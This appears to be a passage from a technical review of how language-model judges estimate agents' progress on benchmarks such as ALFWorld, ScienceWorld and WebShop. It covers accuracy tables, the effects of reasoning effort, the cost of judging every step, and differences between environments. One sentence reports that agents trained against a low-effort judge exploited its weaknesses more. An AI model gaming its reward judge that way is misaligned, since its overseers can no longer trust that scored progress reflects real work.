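$$\Phi(x) = \phi_z, \qquad z = \max\{k : x \succeq m_k\}$$

where $x \succeq m_k$ means that the judge considers *x* at least as far along as milestone *k*. The score is a staircase: an agent carrying the cup stays at 0.25 until it reaches the sink. The judge needs no training, but somebody must supply one successful attempt for every task, which a direct question does not require.

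### How well models compare and place

Zhao and colleagues tested seven open models on comparisons and milestone placement in ALFWorld and ScienceWorld, without training them for either task. The figures are percentages of correct answers, and the last row is the mean of the seven models.

| Model | Comparison, ALFWorld | Comparison, ScienceWorld | Milestone, ALFWorld | Milestone, ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
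| Chance | 50.0 | 50.0 | 20.0 | 15.3 |
| MiMo-VL-7B | 92.7 | 97.3 | 58.0 | 63.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 80.0 | 81.3 | 60.0 | 48.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 95.3 | 96.7 | 80.7 | 76.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 93.3 | 94.7 | 82.0 | 81.3 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 91.3 | 97.3 | 86.7 | 80.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B | 90.0 | 98.0 | 88.0 | 85.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 92.7 | 94.7 | 86.7 | 70.0 |
| Mean | 90.8 | 94.3 | 77.4 | 72.0 |

Across both environments, the models chose the more advanced situation 92.5% of the time and the right milestone 74.7% of the time, both far above chance. Every model except Qwen2.5-VL-7B got at least 90% of the comparisons right in each environment. Milestone accuracy varied much more, from 58% to 88% in ALFWorld and from 48% to 85% in ScienceWorld.

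Every accuracy in the table is a multiple of 1/150, which suggests that each test had 150 items. If so, a score of about 91% has a margin of error of four or five points either way, so the ranking of the better models on comparisons means little. MiMo-VL-7B matches models more than four times its size on ALFWorld comparisons, but it places only 58% of situations on the right milestone, 24 points below Qwen2.5-VL-72B. That contrast is too large to be noise, so being good at comparisons evidently does not guarantee being good at placement.

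### What the gap shows

A model may judge which of two attempts is ahead more reliably than how far either has got because order is easier to judge than magnitude. The results fit this explanation, but the gap in reliability has other possible causes.

One explanation for the drop in accuracy from comparison to placement is that placement takes several decisions. The 20% chance level for ALFWorld implies five milestones, although the recipe's minimum would be six. With five milestones, a judge must decide whether the agent has passed each of four boundaries. If it got each decision right 90.8% of the time, independently, it would get all four right 68% of the time. The same calculation gives about 72% for ScienceWorld, where the chance level implies between six and seven milestones. The models scored 77.4% and 72.0%, respectively. Independence is a crude assumption, and distant boundaries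 should be easier to judge than near ones. Still, the drop is no larger than one would expect from a judge that could only compare.

Another possible cause is the way Zhao and colleagues label the placement test. They do not check which milestone descriptions a situation satisfies. They look up the environment's progress score at the point where the expert reached each milestone, written $s_k$, and take as the right answer

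$$y(x) = \max\{k : s_k \le P(x)\}$$

where P is the planner-based score in ALFWorld and the game's score in ScienceWorld. This can contradict the descriptions. Suppose a ladder for the potato task has the milestone "potato located". An agent that sees the potato and then walks to the microwave without it still needs six actions, as many as at the start, so its correct label is "not started". A judge could reasonably answer "potato located" and be wrong. In the ScienceWorld task with the baby wolf, where the score stays flat while the agent carries the wolf indoors, a ladder might have one milestone for picking up the wolf and another for reaching the hallway with it. Both would have the same $s_k$, and an agent still standing in the yard with the wolf would already have the hallway as its label.

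The selection of items also favours comparison. In ALFWorld, Zhao and colleagues filtered out near-ties, which are likely to be the hardest pairs, but kept situations that fall just short of a milestone. In ScienceWorld they removed only exact ties, and the models still got 94.3% of the comparisons right. Near-tie filtering therefore cannot explain the high accuracy there, though close pairs may be uncommon because ScienceWorld's score tends to move in jumps.

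Zhao and colleagues did not ask any model to score the same items from 0 to 100, so their results don't show how well models give direct numerical scores. The placement test doesn't measure this either, since it checks only whether the judge picked the right milestone. A miss by one milestone counts the same as a miss by four, and the coordinates (0.10 for seeing the cup, for instance) are never compared with true progress. The 92.5% also can't be compared with an EPIC distance from RewardPrediction, whose labels treat failed attempts differently.

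The evidence comparing the two forms of question comes from other kinds of task. *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (Yu, 2026) found that language-model judges were 7 to 10 percentage points more accurate when they compared two outcomes than when they scored each separately, and the gap was larger for the stronger judge. The tasks were simulated control problems, and the judge compared how well two attempts went from a given moment on, which is closer to return than to realised progress. The judge was also near chance when both attempts were failures of about the same quality. The ALFWorld filter removes close pairs like these, so the accuracy of comparisons in practice probably depends a good deal on how many such pairs the judge has to decide.

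*MENLO* (2025), a study of how native-like model responses sound in 47 languages, found that judges scored responses more accurately when they saw them side by side than one at a time. Accuracy at identifying the preferred response rose by up to 18 points, and agreement with the correct ratings rose by up to 12.4 points on macro-F1, a measure that weights every rating level equally. Adding a few worked examples to the single-response prompt helped much less. A progress judge might likewise score more accurately if it saw a second attempt at the same task for reference, though these results come from judging single responses, not agents at work.

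Judges that rank trajectories similarly can also give them quite different scores. In *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (2026), two models, Qwen 3.8-27B and Gemini 3.8-Flash, scored the same 2,070 agent trajectories with the same prompts. Their completion scores, from 0 to 1, had a correlation of 0.89, but Qwen's mean was 0.18 and Gemini's was 0.35. The mean absolute difference between their scores equals the difference between their means to three decimals, so Gemini must have scored practically every trajectory at least as high as Qwen did. On another measure, rated from 1 to 5, Gemini was slightly harsher on average. A user who replaced one model with the other would keep roughly the same ranking of agents but would have to reset any threshold, such as a rule to stop at 0.9.

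### Asking for expected return

*Agentic Monte Carlo* (Hwang, Suri and colleagues, 2026) also explicitly asks the model for a different quantity, the expected future reward from the current state. The model receives the instruction, the history of states and actions, and the current state. For WebShop, the prompt tells the model to consider the attributes, type, options and price of the products on display, and asks for a number from 0 to 1. For ScienceWorld, the range is −1 to 1 because a serious mistake ends the task with a reward of −1. The ScienceWorld prompt also tells the model to penalise heavily any state in which the game has just failed to recognise a command. In the zero-shot version, the reply must contain only a number, so the model cannot write out its reasoning.

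The prompts nevertheless mix expected return with progress, since they include the instruction to infer both "progress and likelihood of success". They also omit the step limit (10 in WebShop and 20 in ScienceWorld) and the identity of the agent, both of which affect expected return. At the start of a ScienceWorld task, the correct answer is on average the agent's usual score, which with a standard prompting method was 0.013 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.250 for GPT-4.1-mini. The opening text is the same for both agents, so it gives the judge no basis for choosing between these values.

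A trained estimator can learn such things. Hwang and colleagues trained one for each environment on recorded attempts, usually by the same agent, to predict the sum of later rewards. They kept only the best of several attempts at each task, so the sums it learned to predict are somewhat higher than a true average.

They then used the prompted and the trained estimator in the same procedure. Fifteen copies of an agent attempt the task in parallel. At one or two fixed points, such as step 6 in WebShop, the procedure draws a new set of fifteen from the existing attempts, favouring those with high estimates, which tends to duplicate promising attempts and drop poor ones. The result is the final reward of the best attempt. The baseline runs fifteen attempts without an estimator and is scored the same way.

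| Environment | Agent | No estimator | Prompted | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | Llama-3.2-11B | 0.562 | 0.556 | 0.625 |
| WebShop | GPT-4.1-mini | 0.403 | 0.418 | 0.488 |
| WebShop | GPT-5.1 | 0.519 | 0.522 | 0.543 |
| ScienceWorld | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.311 | 0.305 | 0.347 |
| ScienceWorld | GPT-4.1-mini | 0.616 | 0.640 | 0.673 |
| ScienceWorld | GPT-5.1 | 0.533 | 0.506 | 0.597 |

The prompted estimator raised the score in three cases and lowered it in three, by at most 0.027, which is within the noise of three repeated runs. The trained estimator raised it in all six, by 0.024 to 0.085. In TextCraft, a crafting game, the trained estimator also did better than the prompted one with two of the three agents. With the third, GPT-5.1, which already scored 0.889 without help, both estimators lowered the score, and the trained one lowered it more. On two other sets of tasks, about weather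 and films, the trained estimator did better than the prompted one in eight of twelve comparisons and equally well in the other four.

A different prompt, for WebShop only, scored slightly higher than the zero-shot one. It includes two worked examples and asks the model to analyse the attempt, then give a score from 1 to 10. With the Llama agent it reached 0.580, compared with 0.562 for the baseline and 0.625 for the trained estimator.

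These scores measure the agent's performance, and Hwang and colleagues do not report how far either estimator was from the true return. A prompted estimator could rank attempts correctly and still be of little use in this procedure, because the chance of keeping an attempt depends on the size of the estimates. In WebShop, an attempt with estimate V has a weight proportional to $e^V$. In one pair of attempts, the trained estimator gave 0.6 to an agent that had found a matching product and 0.1 to one that had returned to the search page, which makes the first attempt $e^{0.5}$, or 1.65, times as likely to be drawn. If a prompted model had scored the same attempts 0.35 and 0.30, the order would have been the same but the ratio would have been only 1.05, and the procedure would have chosen between them almost at random.

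## How reasoning changes the error

Shen and colleagues report errors on RewardPrediction for Qwen3-14B with and without reasoning, and for gpt-oss-20b at low and medium reasoning effort. The errors are EPIC distances, so lower is better.

| Environment | Qwen3-14B, no reasoning | Qwen3-14B, reasoning | Change | gpt-oss-20b, low | gpt-oss-20b, medium | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 0.395 | 0.370 | −0.025 | 0.368 | 0.366 | −0.002 |
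| ScienceWorld | 0.542 | 0.371 | −0.171 | 0.394 | 0.391 | −0.003 |
| WebShop | 0.403 | 0.356 | −0.047 | 0.376 | 0.374 | −0.002 |
| BlocksWorld | 0.466 | 0.436 | −0.030 | 0.362 | 0.363 | +0.001 |
| TextWorld | 0.316 | 0.211 | −0.105 | 0.119 | 0.115 | −0.004 |
| Overall | 0.424 | 0.349 | −0.075 | 0.324 | 0.322 | −0.002 |

Turning on reasoning reduced Qwen's overall distance by 0.075, or about 18%. Raising gpt-oss's reasoning effort from low to medium reduced its distance by only 0.002, and the distance in each environment changed by no more than 0.004.

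Turning reasoning on reduced the distance much more in some environments than in others. The distance fell by about a third in ScienceWorld and TextWorld, which together account for 73% of the total reduction, and by 6% to 12% in the other three environments. These changes correspond to a rise in correlation from 0.41 to 0.72 in ScienceWorld and from 0.69 to 0.73 in ALFWorld.

Without reasoning, Qwen's distance in ScienceWorld was worse than the 0.508 of the monotonic baseline, which ignores the text and raises its score with every step. With reasoning, it was level with its distance in ALFWorld. Domains with larger errors without reasoning did not always improve more. Reasoning reduced the error by only 0.030 in BlocksWorld, where it had been second-largest, and by 0.105 in TextWorld, where it had been smallest.

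The results have no error bars, but a rough calculation shows which changes are likely to be real. Suppose each pair of trajectories has its own distance, as the baseline's figures suggest, and the change in distance has a standard deviation of 0.2 across pairs. The standard error would then be 0.014 for the 191 pairs in ScienceWorld and 0.016 for the 150 in TextWorld, and both gains would be far larger than that. The gains in ALFWorld and BlocksWorld would be a little over two standard errors, so they are less certain. The differences between low and medium effort are too small to mean much.

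### Possible causes of the gain

Shen and colleagues inspected the reasoning and concluded that it improves the scores because the judge keeps track of a *belief state*, an updated account of the current state of the world, and works out what the goal requires. In the potato task, for example, the judge might note that the agent is holding a hot potato and still has to put it on the table. They add that this tracking breaks down in open-ended environments and works somewhat better in structured ones, such as TextWorld, where a task resembles a checklist, and BlocksWorld, where the judge can work backwards from the goal.

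If this explanation is right, reasoning should help most where the judge has to piece the current state together from the log. TextWorld and BlocksWorld fit this prediction. In TextWorld, the judge must remember keys and unlocked safes, and the gain was large. In BlocksWorld, the text states where the blocks are, so the judge has less to remember, and the gain was small. ALFWorld does not fit. The judge can tell whether the agent is holding a hot potato only from earlier in the log, yet ALFWorld had the smallest gain. ScienceWorld is also hard to reconcile with the explanation, because it is surely one of the more open-ended environments and it had the largest gain.

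Shen and colleagues do not report how often the reasoning tracked the state correctly, or whether the score was more accurate when it did. A more direct test would change one fact in the reasoning, such as whether the potato is hot, and see whether the score changes. Their results with StateFactory offer some indirect support for the idea that tracking the state makes the score more accurate. StateFactory requires the model to write out the state, and with it the same increase in effort, from low to medium, lowers the distance much more (from 0.36 to 0.30).

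Another possible cause of Qwen's gain is the prompt wording, since only the reasoning prompt includes the word "strictly". In the earlier potato example, Judge C differs from Judge A only in giving 0.3 to every failed step, which raises its distance from 0.089 to 0.248. If "strictly" only removed such unearned credit, it could still produce a gain twice as large as Qwen's overall gain, even though the judge tracked progress no better.

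The no-reasoning prompt's instruction to score the final state should be most harmful in ALFWorld, where the last observation can omit what the agent is holding. But ALFWorld gained the least from the other prompt, so this difference in wording probably mattered little there.

The results table and the appendix name different Qwen models, so it is also unclear how much the model reasoned under either prompt. If the older Qwen-2.5-14B produced the results and kept to the required score-only reply, it wrote no reasoning under either prompt, and the whole gain came from the wording. If Qwen3 produced them, the comparison could instead understate the benefit of reasoning. Shen and colleagues describe turning reasoning off with an instruction in the prompt, and a Qwen3 model whose thinking mode was still on might have reasoned anyway.

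### The same prompt with and without thinking

Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, avoided the problem of wording by using the same prompt whether thinking was on or off. They tested three small Qwen3 models, with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. Each model judged which of two responses to a user's request was better, and saw every pair in both orders to cancel out any preference for the first or second position.

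Thinking raised average accuracy by about ten percentage points for all three models. The 4-billion-parameter model improved from 77.1% to 96.1% on reasoning problems and from 60.1% to 78.8% on difficult chat comparisons, but gained only one point on ordinary chat, where its accuracy was already 95.1%. Thinking also made it less sensitive to padding. When the worse response was made longer, the model's consistency was 83.5% with thinking and 73.9% without.

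This makes it more plausible that reasoning itself helped Qwen on RewardPrediction, since the model family is the same and the wording cannot explain the difference. But the task is different, because choosing between two finished responses does not require a judge to decide whether an agent is 40% or 60% of the way through a chore.

A rubric sometimes helped more than reasoning. For judging safety, the 4-billion-parameter model reached 87.7% with thinking, but 95.3% without thinking when the prompt included a rubric describing a good refusal. Jayarao and colleagues suggest that safety judgements depend on a specific policy, which a model can get from a rubric but not from free reasoning. Progress labels also depend to some extent on specific rules. A judge cannot work out by reasoning that the benchmark counts a walk to the countertop as a sixth of the task, because neither prompt mentions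 the rule.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Is Not Free*, compared the two modes on three sets of such paired responses, using Qwen3 models with up to 8 billion parameters. Reasoning improved accuracy most in mathematics and coding. It helped little in safety and factual knowledge, and in some cases made the judge less accurate. They conclude from individual cases that reasoning helps when a judge has to check something explicitly, is redundant when the answer is apparent, and can hurt when it leads the judge to consider irrelevant matters.

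All three situations can arise in a single household task. The judge has to check the log to tell whether the agent heated this potato or some other object. If the agent is opening its fourth empty drawer, it has clearly achieved little, and a quick answer is enough. A judge that reasons at length about whether the potato might cool on the way to the table could give too low a score to an agent that has done everything right. Nobody has sorted the steps of RewardPrediction in this way, so it is unclear whether the environments with small gains simply have more steps where a quick answer is enough.

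### Reasons before the score

Each word a language model writes can depend only on the text before it, so an explanation can influence a score only if the model writes the explanation before the score. An explanation written afterward can still be persuasive, even though it had no effect on the score.

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) measured the effect of this order. A judge rated 54 collections of source code from 1 to 5, and Wahi compared the ratings with reference scores. Over five rounds, changes to the instructions, including a request for step-by-step verification, produced no lasting improvement. In the sixth round, Wahi kept the rubric unchanged and moved the rationale ahead of the score. Exact agreement rose from 42.6% to 51.9%, and mean absolute error fell from 0.72 to 0.57 points.

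The improvement is less dramatic when counted in cases, with 28 exact matches instead of 23, and the original instructions had already produced 25. Engineers scored only 15 of the 54 collections, and a model that Wahi had tuned to agree with them scored the other 39. Still, changing the order takes almost no effort, and the reason for the effect is easy to understand.

A judge also needs enough tokens to carry out the steps in its prompt. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested whether judges given the transcript of a medical consultation would score a clinical note lower when a fact was missing than when the note was complete. One prompt told the judge to list the facts in the transcript and then look for each of them in the note. With no reasoning and a 1,024-token limit on the answer, the judge ranked the two notes correctly 54.6% of the time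 (counting ties as half), barely better than chance. With the same prompt and a reasoning budget, it ranked them correctly 66.9% of the time.

A progress judge also has to detect missing steps. Suppose the goal requires a hot potato and an agent puts a cold one on the table without using the microwave. The log has no entry for the skipped step, so the judge has to compare the log with the goal to find that the potato was never heated. The reasoning prompt in RewardPrediction only includes an instruction to review the history, so the judge may or may not make this check.

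### From a little reasoning to a lot

The flat result for gpt-oss-20b covers only low and medium effort. Shen and colleagues did not try high effort, and their test had no setting that switched the model's reasoning off. The result would look the same if most of the benefit came between no reasoning and low effort, or if some of it came above medium effort.

Grayzel (2026), in *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, tested a wider range of reasoning effort with GPT-OSS-120B, the larger model of the same family. The judge read a problem, a reference solution and a candidate proof, then scored the proof. It agreed with a human grader on pass or fail for 72% of proofs at minimal effort and 84% at the highest setting. The published counts imply that failing every proof in this sample would have given 68.5% agreement, so the judge did only slightly better than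 that at minimal effort. The 12-point rise is much larger than the variation of about two points between repeated runs.

Gemini 3.1 Pro, by contrast, had 84.0% agreement at both its default and high settings, although its reasoning rose from about 2,400 to about 10,400 tokens per proof. The cost of 200 gradings rose from $7.07 to $28.61. Ten pass-or-fail decisions changed, but their effects on agreement cancelled out. The two models' results are not directly comparable, because Gemini already reasoned substantially at its default setting, while GPT-OSS started with almost no reasoning.

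The ten changed decisions suggest that individual scores on RewardPrediction may also have changed, even where the average barely moved, such as from 0.324 to 0.322. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) reports a similar effect for agents, using eight models on four benchmarks. Higher effort often raised the overall success rate, but agents failed some tasks they had solved at lower effort.

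*Late but Valuable* (Barazandeh, Lundell and Lugo-Martinez, 2026) tested Claude Haiku 5.5 without reasoning and at low, medium and high effort. The model saw a few noisy measurements of a simulated laboratory sample and had to accept it, reject it or continue working on it. Because the simulation is fully specified, the researchers could calculate the best decision exactly and measure regret, the expected value lost by choosing something else. Over 1,200 decisions, mean regret was 0.268 without reasoning and 0.057 at low effort. Raising effort from low to medium or from medium to high produced no detectable improvement, and the confidence intervals rule out changes much larger than 0.02.

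As in the RewardPrediction results, switching reasoning on brought a large gain, followed by a plateau, but here a single model showed both. About 70% of the gain came from cases in which the model without thinking asked to continue although accepting was best. The prompt did not say that time had run out, so the model had to work this out from the durations of the remaining actions and the cutoff. This takes only a short calculation, and further thought adds nothing once it is done. Checking a log to see whether an agent has heated a potato is a similarly short task.

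Barazandeh and colleagues detected no benefit even from switching thinking on in the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5. Its regret was 0.062 in the fast mode and 0.047 with thinking, but the interval for the difference included zero. A model that already makes good quick decisions may have little to gain from thinking. Qwen3-14B and gpt-oss-20b are both small, so their results may overstate how much reasoning would help a better judge.

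Some evidence suggests that raising reasoning effort above low continues to help. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained judges to imitate the reasoning of gpt-oss-120b at different levels of effort, and those trained on higher effort were more accurate. Unequal training data may explain part of the difference between the low-effort judge, which had about 125,000 examples, and the medium-effort judge, which had about 165,000. Agents trained against the low-effort judge also exploited its weaknesses more.

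The name of an effort setting is a poor guide to how much a model reasons. In another experiment by Barazandeh and colleagues, 45% of Haiku's answers at low effort arrived within 2.1 seconds, and 96% of those contained no reasoning, although the setting allowed it. Shen and colleagues give no token counts for gpt-oss, so it is unclear whether medium effort made it reason much more about each step or only slightly more.

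### A frontier judge of progress

Nobody appears to have published results for a frontier model of late 2026 on RewardPrediction or a similar test in text environments. The nearest equivalent is *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which used three OpenAI models to judge agents that operate a desktop computer. From most to least expensive, the models were GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna.

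Each task has about nine subgoals, which the agent must complete in order. For every step, human annotators recorded which subgoal the agent was working on, whether that subgoal was feasible, whether the step made progress and whether the step completed the subgoal. The judge answered the same questions. Its progress estimate was the share of subgoals it marked as completed, so six of nine gave 67%. The table gives the mean absolute error of these estimates in percentage points. A second human's estimates had an error of 4.0 points.

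| Reasoning effort | Sol | Terra | Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.5 | 8.7 | 13.3 |
| Low | 9.5 | 10.2 | 11.0 |
| Medium | 7.5 | 9.3 | 12.5 |
| High | 7.4 | 8.7 | 15.1 |
| Extra high | 7.0 | 9.1 | 12.6 |
| Maximum | 7.0 | 7.6 | 10.4 |

Sol follows the pattern of a large early gain and then a plateau, except that its plateau starts at medium effort. Its error fell by 6 points from no reasoning to medium, and by another 0.5 from medium to maximum. Terra and Luna do not follow the pattern. Terra was slightly worse at low effort than with no reasoning, and Luna's error was largest at high effort. There are no error bars, so differences of about a point may be noise, but Luna's rise from 11.0 to 15.1 is less likely to be.

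All three models were worse at judging whether a single step made progress with low reasoning effort than with none. Sol's macro-F1 fell from 69.5 to 65.2, Terra's from 67.6 to 61.3 and Luna's from 53.6 to 46.4. Sol and Terra did better at maximum effort than with no reasoning, but Luna did not. Wang and colleagues suggest that a small budget may cut the reasoning short before it becomes useful. Their scoring complicates the comparison because it counts a progress answer only when the judge has correctly answered the feasibility question, so the set of steps scored varies with the effort setting.

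With more reasoning, Sol also marked fewer subgoals as infeasible for the agent. It did so in 9.7% of cases with no reasoning and 5.1% at maximum effort, compared with 15.3% for the humans. This part of the judgement therefore got worse with reasoning, although the error in the overall estimate fell.

These results show that reasoning can matter a great deal for a much stronger judge than those in RewardPrediction. However, the judge was given a list of subgoals, screenshots instead of text, and the whole attempt at once, including how each step turned out. The results therefore don't measure how well such a judge would score a prefix.

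### The cost of reasoning at every step

A progress judge that scores every prefix pays for its reasoning again at each step. Suppose an attempt has T steps, the goal and instructions take up *p* tokens, each entry in the log takes up *a*, and the judge writes *r* tokens of reasoning per score. Ignoring the few tokens of the score itself, the totals are

$$\text{tokens read} = pT + a\,\frac{T(T+1)}{2}, \qquad \text{tokens written} = rT$$

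If a judge rereads the log after every step, with 200 tokens of instructions, 40 per log entry and 500 of reasoning each time, a seven-step attempt takes 2,520 input tokens and 3,500 output tokens. A fifty-step attempt takes 61,000 input tokens and 25,000 output tokens. Providers usually charge more for output tokens. If these cost five times as much as input tokens, reasoning accounts for 87% of the cost of judging the short attempt and 67% for the long one.

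Caching can reduce the computation needed to read the prompt. In the RewardPrediction prompts, the log comes before the scoring instructions, so each call begins with nearly the same text as the previous one, and a server can reuse its earlier computation for that text. It cannot reuse the reasoning, because the judge generates new reasoning at every step.

Prices vary widely. In Barazandeh and colleagues' study, a thousand decisions by Haiku cost $0.31 without thinking, $0.55 at low effort and $0.75 at high. At those rates, scoring a fifty-step attempt with one judgement per step would cost between two and four cents. At the rates Grayzel paid for Gemini 3.1 Pro to grade proofs, which are longer and harder to assess, fifty judgements would cost $1.77 at the default setting and $7.15 at high.

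Time may matter more than money if the agent has to wait for each score. Haiku's median response time was 0.88 seconds in fast mode and 2.06 seconds with low-effort thinking, or 44 and 103 seconds over fifty steps. The slowest 1% of answers took more than 8.6 seconds at low effort and more than 14.2 seconds at high effort. At low effort, an attempt with fifty judgements would have about a 40% chance of at least one such delay. An agent that asks for scores on three possible actions before each move would need 150 judgements over fifty steps, although it could request each set of three together.

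The extra computation for reasoning looks smaller when a judge reads an attempt only once. Jayarao and colleagues found that thinking increased the 4-billion-parameter model's total computation by a factor of only 1.8, because the total also includes reading the two responses. In OSWorld-Pro, the judge read about 145,000 tokens per task, mostly screenshots, and wrote between 2,000 and 12,000. Moving Sol from no reasoning to medium effort raised the total cost by 5%, from $189 to $199, and nearly halved the error. Scoring every prefix of a hundred-step attempt separately would require about fifty times as much reading. A single call with moderate reasoning is clearly better value for reviewing finished attempts, but it can't provide a score while the agent is still working.

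A judge that runs during the attempt could save money by reasoning about only some of the steps. Zhang and colleagues train a router, a small model that decides for each comparison whether the judge should reason, subject to a fixed budget. They note that judging without reasoning is preferable when it would give the same answer, because it is cheaper. For example, while an agent searching for a potato is opening empty drawers, a quick score is probably enough until it finds the potato.

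## Why the error differs between environments

For gpt-oss-20b at medium effort, the most accurate judge that Shen and colleagues tested, one environment is easy and four are about equally hard. The last column of the table shows how far the judge's EPIC distance falls below that of the monotonic baseline, which ignores the text.

| Environment | EPIC distance | Approximate correlation | Gain over baseline |
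|---|---|---|---|
| TextWorld | 0.115 | 0.97 | 0.421 |
| BlocksWorld | 0.363 | 0.74 | 0.226 |
| ALFWorld | 0.366 | 0.73 | 0.166 |
| WebShop | 0.374 | 0.72 | 0.161 |
| ScienceWorld | 0.391 | 0.69 | 0.117 |

The correlations come from turning the distance formula around, which gives

$$\rho = 1 - 2D^2$$

The conversion is rough because each published distance is an average. If distances vary between trajectory pairs, the average correlation is lower than the formula gives. A standard deviation of 0.2, for example, would lower it by 0.08, to between about 0.61 and 0.66 in the four harder environments.

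With the same assumed spread, the gap of 0.028 between BlocksWorld and ScienceWorld is about one and a half standard errors, so the order of the four harder environments may be due to chance. The order also depends on the model. For Qwen3-14B with reasoning, BlocksWorld is the hardest environment (0.436) and WebShop is the second easiest (0.356). TextWorld is the easiest for both models by a wide margin.

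TextWorld is also the only environment where the distance is low enough to show that the judge tracks progress. A judge that recognised successful attempts but gave all their steps the same score would have a distance of about 0.3. The judge's distance is far below that in TextWorld and slightly above it in every other environment.

### What the judge has to work out

**TextWorld** goals list much of the solution. In one, the agent has to lift a keycard, take a knife and place the knife on a board. The agent takes the keycard, unlocks a chest, opens it, takes the knife and puts it on the board. The game confirms each action and prints "The End" after the last. The label rises by 0.2 with each of these five actions, so a judge that checks off completed instructions will give scores close to the labels. The judge still has to read carefully, because in the paired failure the agent picks up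 the wrong type of keycard.

In **BlocksWorld**, the judge can see the full state, but the goal gives only the final arrangement, so the judge has to work out the moves. In one task, the agent has to put red on blue and blue on orange, and it needs five of its eight moves before it can make either stack. The progress label is already 0.63 by then, but a judge that does not plan ahead would see only that the agent had taken a pile apart.

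ALFWorld hides the contents of closed containers and the number of steps remaining. In one task, the agent has to put a CD in a safe. It finds the CD, takes it, walks to the safe and only then discovers that the safe is closed. Opening the safe adds a fifth step, so the first step is labelled 0.20 instead of 0.25, but a judge scoring the first step can't know that the safe is closed.

**WebShop** states product titles, prices and options explicitly, and the judge has to compare them with the request. Browsing is the difficult part to score. *AgentPRM* (Xi, Liao and colleagues, 2025) argues that actions in agent tasks are not clearly right or wrong. An agent can undo a bad click with the back button, and a necessary detour, such as visiting a login page before posting a comment, can look like a move away from the goal.

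The WebShop labels credit every click in a successful session, so a judge can give reasonable scores and still differ from the labels. Suppose a judge gives the sandal shopper 0.2 for the search, nothing more for paging through results, 0.6 for opening a suitable sandal, 0.8 for choosing black and 1 for buying it. If the judge also gives 0 to every step of the paired failure, its distance from the labels is still 0.16.

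In ScienceWorld, the judge has to guess which accomplishments the game rewards. In the baby-wolf task, half of the total score comes from focusing on the wolf. A judge that scored the successful attempt by t/T and gave the failed one 0 would have a distance of 0.155 on this pair. That corresponds to a loss of 0.05 in correlation, whereas the actual judge loses about 0.31 in ScienceWorld. This kind of mismatch with the game's scoring therefore probably explains only a small part of the judge's error there.

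### Structured and open-ended tasks

Shen and colleagues attribute the difference to judges keeping track of the state better in structured tasks than in open-ended ones. This explanation fits the extremes, TextWorld and ScienceWorld. BlocksWorld, which they also count as structured, has the second-largest gain over the baseline.

A complete description of the state evidently does not make progress easy to score. BlocksWorld describes the whole state and ALFWorld hides much of it, yet their distances are nearly the same (0.363 and 0.366). BlocksWorld is also the hardest environment for Qwen, and StateFactory has its largest error there.

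The error may also differ because the labels follow the written parts of the goal more closely in some environments than in others. Shen and colleagues do not discuss this, so it is an inference, but their nine printed trajectory pairs allow a rough check. The check uses a simple judge that counts how many parts of the goal the agent has completed, gives no credit for preparation, and gives every failed step 0. The table shows the judge's distance on each pair.

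| Environment | Parts counted | Distance on printed pairs | gpt-oss-20b, whole environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextWorld | Three instructions quoted from the goal | 0.13, 0.14 | 0.115 |
| BlocksWorld | Required block positions | 0.31, 0.39 | 0.363 |
| ALFWorld | The environment's goal-conditions | 0.26, 0.42 | 0.366 |
| WebShop | Opening a suitable product, buying it | 0.16, 0.28 | 0.374 |
| ScienceWorld | Focusing on the animal, delivering it | 0.12 | 0.391 |

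This crude rule reproduces the large gap between TextWorld and BlocksWorld, because nearly every labelled step in TextWorld completes something the goal mentions, while most labelled steps in BlocksWorld are preparation. The rule also gives about the right distance in ALFWorld, where the CD task has only one condition and four of its five steps get no credit.

The rule fails in ScienceWorld, where it predicts one of the smallest distances but the real judge has its largest. One printed pair may not represent 30 kinds of task, but the labels there follow the game's partial credit, which should favour a judge that counts accomplishments. Something else must make ScienceWorld difficult, such as long logs, unfamiliar procedures or scoring rules that the text does not reveal.

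### Separating the labels from the difficulty

Researchers could test how much the labels matter without rerunning the judge, by comparing its existing scores with several sets of labels for the same trajectories: t/T, the planner's count of remaining steps, the share of goal-conditions met and the native score. If the ranking of the environments by error changed with the labels, much of the difference would come from the labeling convention. If ScienceWorld remained hard to judge under every set of labels, the difficulty would lie in the task or the text.

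A second experiment could keep the trajectories and labels and rewrite only the goals. The TextWorld goal would become "put the knife on the board", without the intermediate instructions, and the BlocksWorld goal would list the moves. If goal wording matters as much as the counting rule suggests, TextWorld's distance should rise towards 0.35 and BlocksWorld's should fall. If TextWorld's distance stayed low, its short, explicit observations would be a better explanation.

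Evidence that does not use t/T labels is mixed. The models that Zhao and colleagues tested correctly identified which of two situations was further along 94% of the time in ScienceWorld and 91% of the time in ALFWorld. This suggests that ScienceWorld is not inherently harder to judge, although the labels in that study also differ between the two environments.

*AgentRM* (Xia, Fan and colleagues, 2025) found ScienceWorld much harder for a judge that selects among finished attempts. An agent made five attempts at each task, and an 8-billion-parameter language model picked the one it judged best. The paper compared the average reward of these picks with that of a single attempt in which the agent always took its most likely action, and with that of the attempts picked by a trained reward model.

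| Environment | Single attempt | Prompted judge's choice | Trained model's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 51.1 | 59.0 | 67.7 |
| WebShop | 57.8 | 55.6 | 62.4 |
| ScienceWorld | 48.5 | 29.3 | 50.1 |

The fall from 48.5 to 29.3 may not be entirely due to the judge, because sampling five varied attempts may itself lower their average quality. But the trained model reached 50.1 with the same procedure, and its 21-point lead over the judge in ScienceWorld is the largest across nine tasks. The judge only had to choose among finished attempts, so a disagreement about how much each step is worth cannot explain this result.

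The two findings are compatible if close comparisons make ScienceWorld hard. Five attempts by the same agent may resemble each other much more than the items in each pair of the progress test do. Model size may matter too, since the smallest models in that test also matched ScienceWorld situations to the right milestone less often than most of the larger ones did.

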